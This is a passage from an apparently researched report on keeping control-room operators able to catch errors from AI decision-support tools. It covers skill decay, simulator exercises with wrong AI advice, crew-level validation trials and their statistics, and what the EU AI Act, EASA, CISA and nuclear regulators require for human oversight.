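Straight after training, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%. The real loss was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Frank and Kluge took each student's best attempt in week one but first attempt in week three. This choice does not affect the comparison between refreshers, and practice did best each time. For mistakes, its lead over the single test was significant only in the second experiment. Practice also had the advantage of giving students four attempts, while the test gave them one.

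Answering questions was a poor substitute for running the plant. In the second experiment, the students who answered questions instead produced on average less than one litre of purified gas at the final attempt, down from 351 litres after training. Plant managers who rely on quizzes could therefore miss a serious loss of skill.

Reactor operators train for far longer than two hours, and well-learned skills last longer. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 documents, whose experiments tested people after breaks of less than a week to three years. People lost more skill after longer breaks, and experience slowed the loss but did not prevent it. They lost skill faster at tasks with many steps in a fixed order than at tasks they performed routinely, and they retained factual knowledge well. This pattern is a concern for control rooms because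 restarting a plant after a failure is rare and involves many ordered steps.

The review does not support one refresher interval for all skills. In one project it covers, the skill that faded most was simple, standardised and the most familiar to operators, and it faded despite refresher practice. A plant could instead test a few important skills after one, three and six months and use the results to set its own schedule. No published study seems to have measured how quickly licensed reactor or grid operators lose manual skill after adopting an AI tool. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In the observational study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and 22% afterwards.

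The review also found that teams get worse at coordinating and sharing information during a break, beyond what their members individually forget. In one comparison, the teams that coped best after a break had trained with deliberate disruptions to their usual way of working together. The review found no studies of refresher training for whole teams on complex tasks.

### What crews practise now

For decades, American reactor operators have had to requalify at least every two years and take an operating test every year. North American grid standards require emergency training on a simulator or similar technology where an overload could set off a cascading blackout. European air traffic controllers take refresher training that covers abnormal situations and emergencies. Practice varies much more in the chemical industry. *What should I do now?* describes two trials of short refresher training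 in that industry, one in virtual reality with 24 trainee technicians and one on teamwork with 45 people. It also notes that the industry has no standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

No published requalification programme seems to include practice with an AI tool that gives wrong advice. Reactor crews already practise with failed instruments, so adding this would not require a new kind of training. The simulator would need a working copy of the tool, or a display that shows advice the instructor has prepared.

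AI is also entering simulators as a tool for instructors. Under an agreement between Nuclearn and GSE Solutions that Halldale reported in October 2026, instructors would describe a scenario in ordinary language and the software would build it. The software would also summarise crews' performance, explain the plant's physics and adapt quizzes to each trainee. Faster scenario writing could help, since crews need practice with varied failures. However, an instructor who relies on the summaries may not notice that a crew reached the right answer for the wrong reason. The announcement does not mention exercises in which an AI tool fails.

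Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators. If a crew then practises with that tool on the same simulator, the tool may look better than it is, because it could have learned the simulator's departures from the real plant and the exercise would not reveal them.

### A sample session

A two-hour session on the gas tank could cover the main kinds of failure. The crew also does routine work and receives several correct recommendations, so that errors do not become the norm. Nobody tells the crew which events are coming or in what order.

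| Event | What happens | What the instructor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | The tool reports a stuck valve and advises closing the hand valve. The flow meter agrees. | Whether the crew accepts the advice, which reading it checks first, and how long this takes |
| Subtly wrong recommendation | The tool gives the same message, but no gas is flowing through the valve. The supply has failed. | Whether the crew rejects the advice, which reading it gives as the reason, and how soon it switches to the backup supply |
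| Silent tool | The valve sticks partly open. Pressure falls slowly, and the tool shows no fault. | How often the crew looks at the tank beforehand, and how long it takes to notice the fall |
| Full outage | The tool stops during a leak, with the tank at 7 bar and losing 0.2 bar a minute. | How soon someone announces the failure, whether each of the tool's jobs has a new owner, and whether the crew acts in time |

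In a simulator exercise, the tool gives a wrong recommendation with the same wording as the correct one, because familiar advice is easy to approve without reading. After the crew has decided, the instructor pauses the simulator, blanks the screens and asks what the flow meter showed. This would catch operators who, like Reichenbach's students, open the right display but do not take in the number.

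In the outage, the crew has ten minutes before the tank reaches its 5-bar limit. A field operator needs eight minutes to reach and close the hand valve, so the crew has two minutes to decide. The tool's last forecast, "11 minutes to limit", is still on a shared screen but is already a minute out of date. The instructor asks the crew to estimate the time left itself and compares its answer with the simulator's. In a later session, the instructor could also test coordination by removing a phone line or one crew member.

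The instructor should keep the results separate instead of adding them into a single total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. If the test measured only the first, a crew that rejected every recommendation would get full marks. The paper adds that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, so the instructor should also note whether a panel operator took a step that needed the supervisor's approval.

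A single session is useful for teaching a crew but is a poor basis for grading it, because a crew that catches only half of subtle errors has an even chance of passing. If six crews each do four sessions a year, the plant gets 24 results on such errors. An observed catch rate of 50% would then be compatible with a true rate of roughly 30% to 70%. These results can reveal a serious weakness across the plant, but they cannot be used to rank the crews or replace a proper validation of the tool.

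Crews who know they are in an "AI failure" session will check the tool more than they do at work. Hiding an occasional error in ordinary simulator training would show more realistically how much they check. Operators should know that this happens, though, or they may feel tricked and start treating every recommendation as a test.

### Operators who find it harder

Some operators may need different practice. In *A Study on the Influence Mechanism of Cognitive Style on Situation Awareness*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that "field-dependent" nuclear operators, who find it harder to separate a detail from its surroundings, had lower overall awareness than other operators. They were also more easily distracted by other information when they had to understand a situation and predict what would happen next. The researchers also built a model from questionnaires, behaviour and physical signals,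 which was 83.3% accurate.

They suggest using such results in training and in choosing staff. Training is the better use, because with that accuracy the model would be wrong about roughly one person in six, which is too many for deciding who gets a job. For someone who struggles to pick out details, an instructor could begin with a few readings and gradually add distractions. No one has yet tested whether that would help operators catch a tool's errors.

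### Staff time, and the limits of training

Suppose a plant has 30 operators. Four two-hour sessions a year for each operator would take 240 hours in total, and half an hour of manual practice each month would take another 180. Together that is about a quarter of one full-time job, plus instructors, simulator time and scenario writing. This is a modest commitment for a reactor or a national grid, but a much harder one for an ambulance control room that is already short of staff.

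Operators can do some of the practice on the job, without a simulator. Grid operators who use GridOptions to plan the next day's switching could prepare the plan without it one evening in ten, then compare their plan with the tool's. This keeps them in the habit of making the choices themselves. The plan may be worse on those evenings, so this practice suits work where someone can correct the plan before it takes effect.

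A deeper objection is that training becomes an excuse for a badly designed tool. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to the reliance of human factors on training and procedures. If a display hides the flow reading that contradicts an AI tool's advice behind two menus, a manager who can point to a course on automation bias is under less pressure to fix it. When an operator misses the reading, the course makes the mistake look like the operator's fault.

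The experiments partly support this objection. The students' simulator hid every reading until they clicked on it, then showed it for only ten seconds. Displaying the decisive reading next to the diagnosis might have prevented more errors than the training did, but neither experiment compared the two. Training also cannot help with a stuck sensor that the crew has no way to check. Plants should fix what they can in the tool and its displays before training people to work around the remaining problems.

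Operators still need practice even when tools are better designed. The skill-decay review describes software that directed people's attention to the relevant information during a task they had not done for some time. They worked faster and made fewer errors while the software was running, but their underlying skill still faded.

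## How should a tool be tested with its operators, and what do the rules require?

Training can prepare operators to catch a tool's errors, but a plant has to test the tool and its operators together to find out whether they do. Developers usually report a tool's accuracy on its own, which is a poor guide to how well the tool and its operators perform together.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a plant is choosing between two tools that diagnose faults. The first is wrong 5% of the time, but operators catch only a fifth of its errors because they look plausible. The second is wrong 8% of the time, but operators catch three-quarters of its errors because most are easier to notice. If operators also reject 1% of correct advice from either tool, and each of those rejections leads to a mistake, the final diagnosis is wrong 5.0% of the time with the first tool and 2.9% with the second,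 so managers who compared only the tools' accuracy would buy the worse one.

A tool can also outperform operators when tested alone, yet not measurably help them, as in Copenhagen. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch from Idaho National Laboratory's work on small language models that search and summarise NRC documents. Automated scores did not always agree with how well the models served their users or how much people trusted them. The paper mentions this result only briefly and gives no numbers, and the users were looking things up, not running a plant.

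### Testing the whole control room

The nuclear industry already tests people and equipment together through integrated system validation, in which real crews run realistic scenarios in a simulator of the complete control room. The NRC describes the method in NUREG-0711 (2012), the guide its staff use to review the human factors of new plants and of changes to existing ones. The company that wants approval runs the test. NRC staff review the method and results, and may watch the trials.

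The company first chooses scenarios, which should cover normal operation, accidents and equipment failures, including the loss of alarms, displays or computerised procedures. In some scenarios, the written procedures should not be enough to identify the problem. NUREG-0711 gives the example of a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. Other scenarios should raise the workload suddenly after a quiet period, or provoke mistakes to see whether the crew can recover. NUREG-0711 also warns against relying too heavily on scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to end well.

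The simulator should match the real control room, including its noise, its lighting and the delay before a reading appears. It should include displays that the scenarios don't need, because a display can affect how people use the ones next to it. Nobody on the test team should have worked on the design. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and the company shouldn't pick its best crews or people who took part in earlier evaluations. Participants should get the plant's normal training until their performance stops changing, but they should not rehearse the test scenarios.

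The company then measures how the plant behaved, how well the crew did its tasks, what the operators knew and how hard they had to work. Before the test, it sets a criterion for each measure and decides whether missing it fails the design or only helps to explain a problem. Criteria can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of existing control rooms or expert judgement. The company should leave a margin when it interprets the results, since crews may vary more in the real plant than in the test. If the results miss a pass/fail criterion, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is acceptable.

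This is much more demanding than the usability test of GridOptions, but it leaves two gaps for AI tools. NUREG-0711's list of failures does not specifically include a tool that keeps running but recommends the wrong action. A company could and should add this failure as a degraded condition. The guide also lets the company treat situational awareness as a diagnostic measure only. The design could then pass even if the crew stabilised the plant by following correct advice without knowing what had gone wrong.

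### From training data to daily use

Integrated system validation comes near the end of a project, but Boring and colleagues propose a framework for language models in nuclear power, GAINE, with tests in four phases: data, development, deployment, and monitoring once the tool is in use. In each phase, developers ask whether they have built the tool correctly (verification), whether it works as intended (validation), and how it compares with other versions or models (benchmarking). Each question has both automated and human tests in every phase, which makes 24 families of tests. The table shows the eight for validation.

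| Phase | Question | Automated test | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the data represent real use? | Data quality checks | Users review whether the data are ready |
| Development | Does the model do the task correctly? | Checks on the model | Users review how developers have tuned it |
| Deployment | Does the system work for users on real tasks? | Readiness tests | Users try it in their normal work |
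| Monitoring | Does it still work for users? | Continuous monitoring | Periodic audit of how people work with it |

For an assistant that summarises alarms, software could look for gaps in the alarm records during the data phase, while operators check that the records include the events they find hardest. During development, an automated test could count the alarms that the summaries leave out, and operators could judge which of them mattered. Crews would then use the assistant in a simulator. Once the assistant is in use, software could track changes in its answers, and an observer could check whether crews have stopped opening the full alarm list, which an accuracy score would not show.

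GAINE helps developers notice a kind of test they have forgotten, but it does not include instructions for running it. It sets no pass marks or numbers of users, and Boring and colleagues leave the choice of specific measures to later work. Many of its human tests also consist of experts judging the model's output. An expert with an hour to review a summary may notice that it omits an alarm, but that is weak evidence that a crew would notice the omission during an emergency.

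The framework also allows developers to skip tests when the risk is low. This is sensible for a narrow tool with no safety role, but it depends on someone judging the risk correctly. Neither of the two published examples, digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors and comparing document-search models, involves a control room.

### What novices can stand in for

Licensed crews are scarce and expensive, so the NRC has developed simplified simulator tasks that novices can do. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments in which novices acted as reactor operators and followed emergency procedures with the help of automation.

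The first experiment compared two versions of the software, one that acted only with the participant's approval and one that acted unless the participant objected. The second version led to faster responses on some tasks, but participants felt more time pressure. More automation did not mean less work in this experiment, although designers often assume it does.

In the other experiment, 31 novices worked with software that was usually right but occasionally failed without warning. They approved about 94% of its recommendations when they had to check a reading, but only about 47% when they had to keep watching for a change. They used the software least on this task, even though it was the hardest. They were also only about 60% accurate on a side task of monitoring gauges, although their main workload was low. Watkins and colleagues see this as a concern for new plants where one crew may have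 to monitor several reactors.

In earlier experiments in the same series, novices' workload resembled that of former operators on simple tasks with clear rules. The researchers had cut the number of controls on the novices' panels by 43% to make the difficulty comparable. Novices can therefore help a developer choose between two displays or identify the tasks most worth testing with a licensed crew.

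Novices are a poor substitute for experienced operators when testing whether operators will rely on a tool appropriately. Watkins and colleagues warn that their results on trust and reliance may not apply to experienced operators. Each novice attended a single session, which is too short for habits to form, and the experiments did not reproduce how a real crew works together. The second experiment's sample was also too small for some of the analysis. With 31 people, it had a 77% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two conditions but only a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation, so its failure to find a strong link between trust and performance is weak evidence that none exists.

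Watkins and colleagues defend testing with novices on the grounds that licensed operators will also lack experience when a plant introduces a new design. Operators will be new to the screens and the software, but they may still know, as a novice probably won't, that a falling tank level and a steady flow cannot both be right.

### A trial with and without the tool

Measuring a tool's effect on crews requires comparing how they perform with and without it. Each crew could work through some scenarios with the tool and others without it. The researchers would swap the scenarios between crews and vary their order, so that differences in difficulty or practice don't favor either condition. When working without the tool, crews should keep their current alarms and procedures. If the tool also gives an earlier warning than the existing alarms, a third condition should provide that warning without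 any recommendation. The formaldehyde experiment lacked this condition.

Crews should use the tool for several weeks before the trial, and most of its advice during the trial should be correct. Each crew would also face one plausible but wrong recommendation, one fault that the tool misses, and one outage, all at unpredictable points. Repeating these events would put the crew on guard.

For a tool that monitors the gas tank, the pass marks might look like this:

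| Situation | Pass mark, set before the trial |
|---|---|
| Correct advice | Crews act at least as fast as they do without the tool |
| Wrong advice | The tank falls below 5 bar no more often than it does without the tool |
| Fault the tool misses | Crews notice the falling pressure at most one minute later than they do without the tool |
| Outage | The crew closes the valve before the tank reaches 5 bar |
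| Awareness, in every situation | Crews explain the cause of the fall at least as often as they do without the tool |

The tool would have to pass all five, so that faster routine work could not make up for more accidents when the advice is wrong. Researchers should ask the same awareness questions in both conditions, and someone who does not know which crews had the tool should score the answers. Researchers should also count how often crews reject correct advice.

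Setting the pass marks before the test prevents the developer from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. If a useless tool is tested on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of favouring it by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

Trial results can go out of date when the tool is updated. NUREG-0711 recommends validation for changes that alter operators' tasks, change how demanding those tasks are, or could affect the interface in ways that harm performance. A new version of an AI model may make different mistakes even if the screens stay the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 of the same 1,000 recorded situations wrong, so both are 95% accurate. If 40 of the new version's errors are in situations the old version got right, operators who have learned the old tool's weaknesses will look for errors in the wrong places. The developer should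 therefore compare the two versions' individual answers after every update, and crews should repeat the relevant part of the trial when the errors occur in different situations.

### What eight crews can prove

A trial like this may have only a handful of crews, and a perfect result from a handful of crews proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n crews pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is

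upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if 31% of all crews would fail the test, a plant that tested eight crews would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing all of them pass.

| Crews tested, none of which fail | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the eight fails, the limit rises to 47%, and bringing it down to 5% would take 93 crews with only that one failure. Researchers would need even more data to compare failure rates with and without the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% without it to 10% with it, they would need about 430 independent runs in each condition.

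Giving each crew more scenarios helps, but not as much as adding the same number of independent runs, because a crew that is weak in one scenario is likely to be weak in others. If eight crews each complete eight scenarios and the results within a crew have a correlation of 0.3, the 64 runs provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper limit is still about 14%.

Recording how close each crew came to failing provides more information from a small sample than counting passes and failures. Suppose eight crews finish an average of 3.2 minutes before the limit, with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times follow a normal distribution, the researchers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of crews would finish in time. Counting only passes and failures, they would need 59 crews, all finishing in time, to support the same claim. However, the times are unlikely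 to follow a normal distribution when the tool gives wrong advice. Some crews will spot the error at once and finish early, while others will follow the advice and finish very late, so the average will describe neither group.

Plants that use the same tool could pool their results and add to them during regular simulator training. Even so, no practical trial will show that crews almost never miss an error, so the plant needs protection that works when they miss one. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, similarly argues that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. It recommends using simpler, independent systems to limit the damage when AI fails.

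Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice once in 100 emergencies, crews miss it 31% of the time, and an automatic shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. If these failures are independent, all three will coincide about three times in a million emergencies, and a trial with eight crews may be good enough. It would not be good enough if the tool, the crew and the shutdown system all read the same faulty sensor, because the failures would no longer be independent.

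### What the main rules demand

None of the main documents on AI in control rooms sets a minimum rate at which operators must catch a tool's errors. The EU's AI Act (2024), which is law, covers human oversight in Article 14. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in aviation in 2024. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

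| Document | Does it bind? | Operators' understanding and training | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | People must be able to understand the tool's limits and override it, and must have training | Developers must test compliance, but the Act prescribes no trial with operators |
| EASA guidance | No | Explanations that suit the user, and training adapted to AI | Developers should show that they meet its objectives, with no set catch rate |
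| CISA and partners | No | Staff should understand AI and keep their manual skills | Recommends testing and human oversight, but sets no standard of proof |
| CNSC, ONR and NRC | No | Training may need to cover spotting AI failures, taking over and restoring the tool | None |
| NUREG-0711 | Not in itself, but NRC staff review designs against it | Test crews need the plant's normal training and stable performance | Yes, for the control room as a whole |

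### Is advice a safety function?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

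The critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, running important digital infrastructure, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Software that classifies emergency calls or prioritizes dispatch has a separate high-risk category, which would probably include a tool like Copenhagen's. Chemical plants have no category of their own. Aviation and rail mostly come under separate European laws.

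These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). A tool already in service by then will generally fall under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), may matter more for what it says about safety components. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for "user assistance" or "performance optimisation" do not count. A developer could try to describe almost any decision support tool in those terms, since the operator still decides, but the word "solely" should limit this. A tool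 meant to stop a gas tank from imploding reduces a risk to people even if it only gives advice. Switching advice for a power grid is harder to classify, because the same plan can prevent an overload and save money.

Developers of tools that do fall under the Act must test them against measures and thresholds that they set in advance, and show that the tools meet the Act's requirements. Read strictly, this includes showing that people can oversee a tool effectively, which would be hard to do without operators. But the Act doesn't specify how to test this, and developers of tools for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. Some may treat a warning in the manual as enough to keep operators aware of automation bias, although a warning alone did not stop most of Bahner's students from overlooking a fault that the automation had missed.

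Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who work on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, consider the Act's approach too general for critical systems and call for more specialised assessment. The 2026 amendment also weakened a broader training duty. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding, a duty that is easier to satisfy and harder to enforce. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems is therefore more useful for control rooms.

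### Aviation and operational technology

In its guidance, EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team, and it expects more evidence as the AI takes on a larger role. A tool that recommends headings to a controller would usually count as assistance. Developers should work out what explanation the user needs and when. This is consistent with the finding that controllers want little beyond the essentials during live traffic.

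The guidance is not binding, but European law already requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems, including people and procedures as well as equipment. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Under the European Union's amendment, aviation law and other sectoral laws will eventually include requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, so they should cover human oversight.

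The principles from CISA and its partners cover a wider range of plants, including chemical works and water systems. They warn that operators may lose manual skills by relying on AI, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend keeping people involved in decisions and having a safe way to keep operating when the AI fails. The advice is good but mainly about security, and a company can follow it without measuring whether its operators catch a wrong recommendation.

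### What nuclear regulators expect

The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC discusses an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions, and says that no specific standard exists for such a system. A regulator could reasonably expect the plant's owner to find the nearest standards on control rooms and software, identify what they don't cover, and deal with the remaining risk.

The paper also distinguishes AI whose output people can check before acting from AI whose output they cannot check in time. Its requirements are stricter for the second kind, because either the AI has to work or another system has to contain the failure. The same decision support tool can be both kinds. A crew has time to check a recommendation about tomorrow's maintenance, but perhaps not one that arrives three minutes before a tank reaches its limit. Owners should therefore classify a tool by its most urgent use.

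In 2024 the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded that they are generally sufficient for AI, though eight areas may need clarification. One of these includes training and human factors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, if AI takes over some of the operators' functions, it is unclear whether their training should still cover those functions and whether the system needs a switch for handing control back. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills suggests that both the training and the switch are needed whenever operators are expected to take over.

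More detailed rules may take a while. The NRC's current guidelines for control-room interfaces, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, January 2026), add a section on combining displays and other resources to support crews, but the summary does not list the automation section as updated. An international project has recommended setting up a group that could write technical guidance on AI, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

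Until then, NUREG-0711 is the closest thing to a rule requiring proof. Software that diagnoses faults or recommends actions would change operators' tasks, so the NRC would have good reason to expect validation with licensed crews. A document search used by engineers in an office probably would not need it. For new types of reactor, the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* directs staff to focus their reviews on the aspects of design and operation that matter most to safety. A company might argue that an advisory tool is not one of these because the operator can always reject its advice. The NRC should accept that argument only if the company has tested its operators with wrong advice in a simulator and shown that they reject it.
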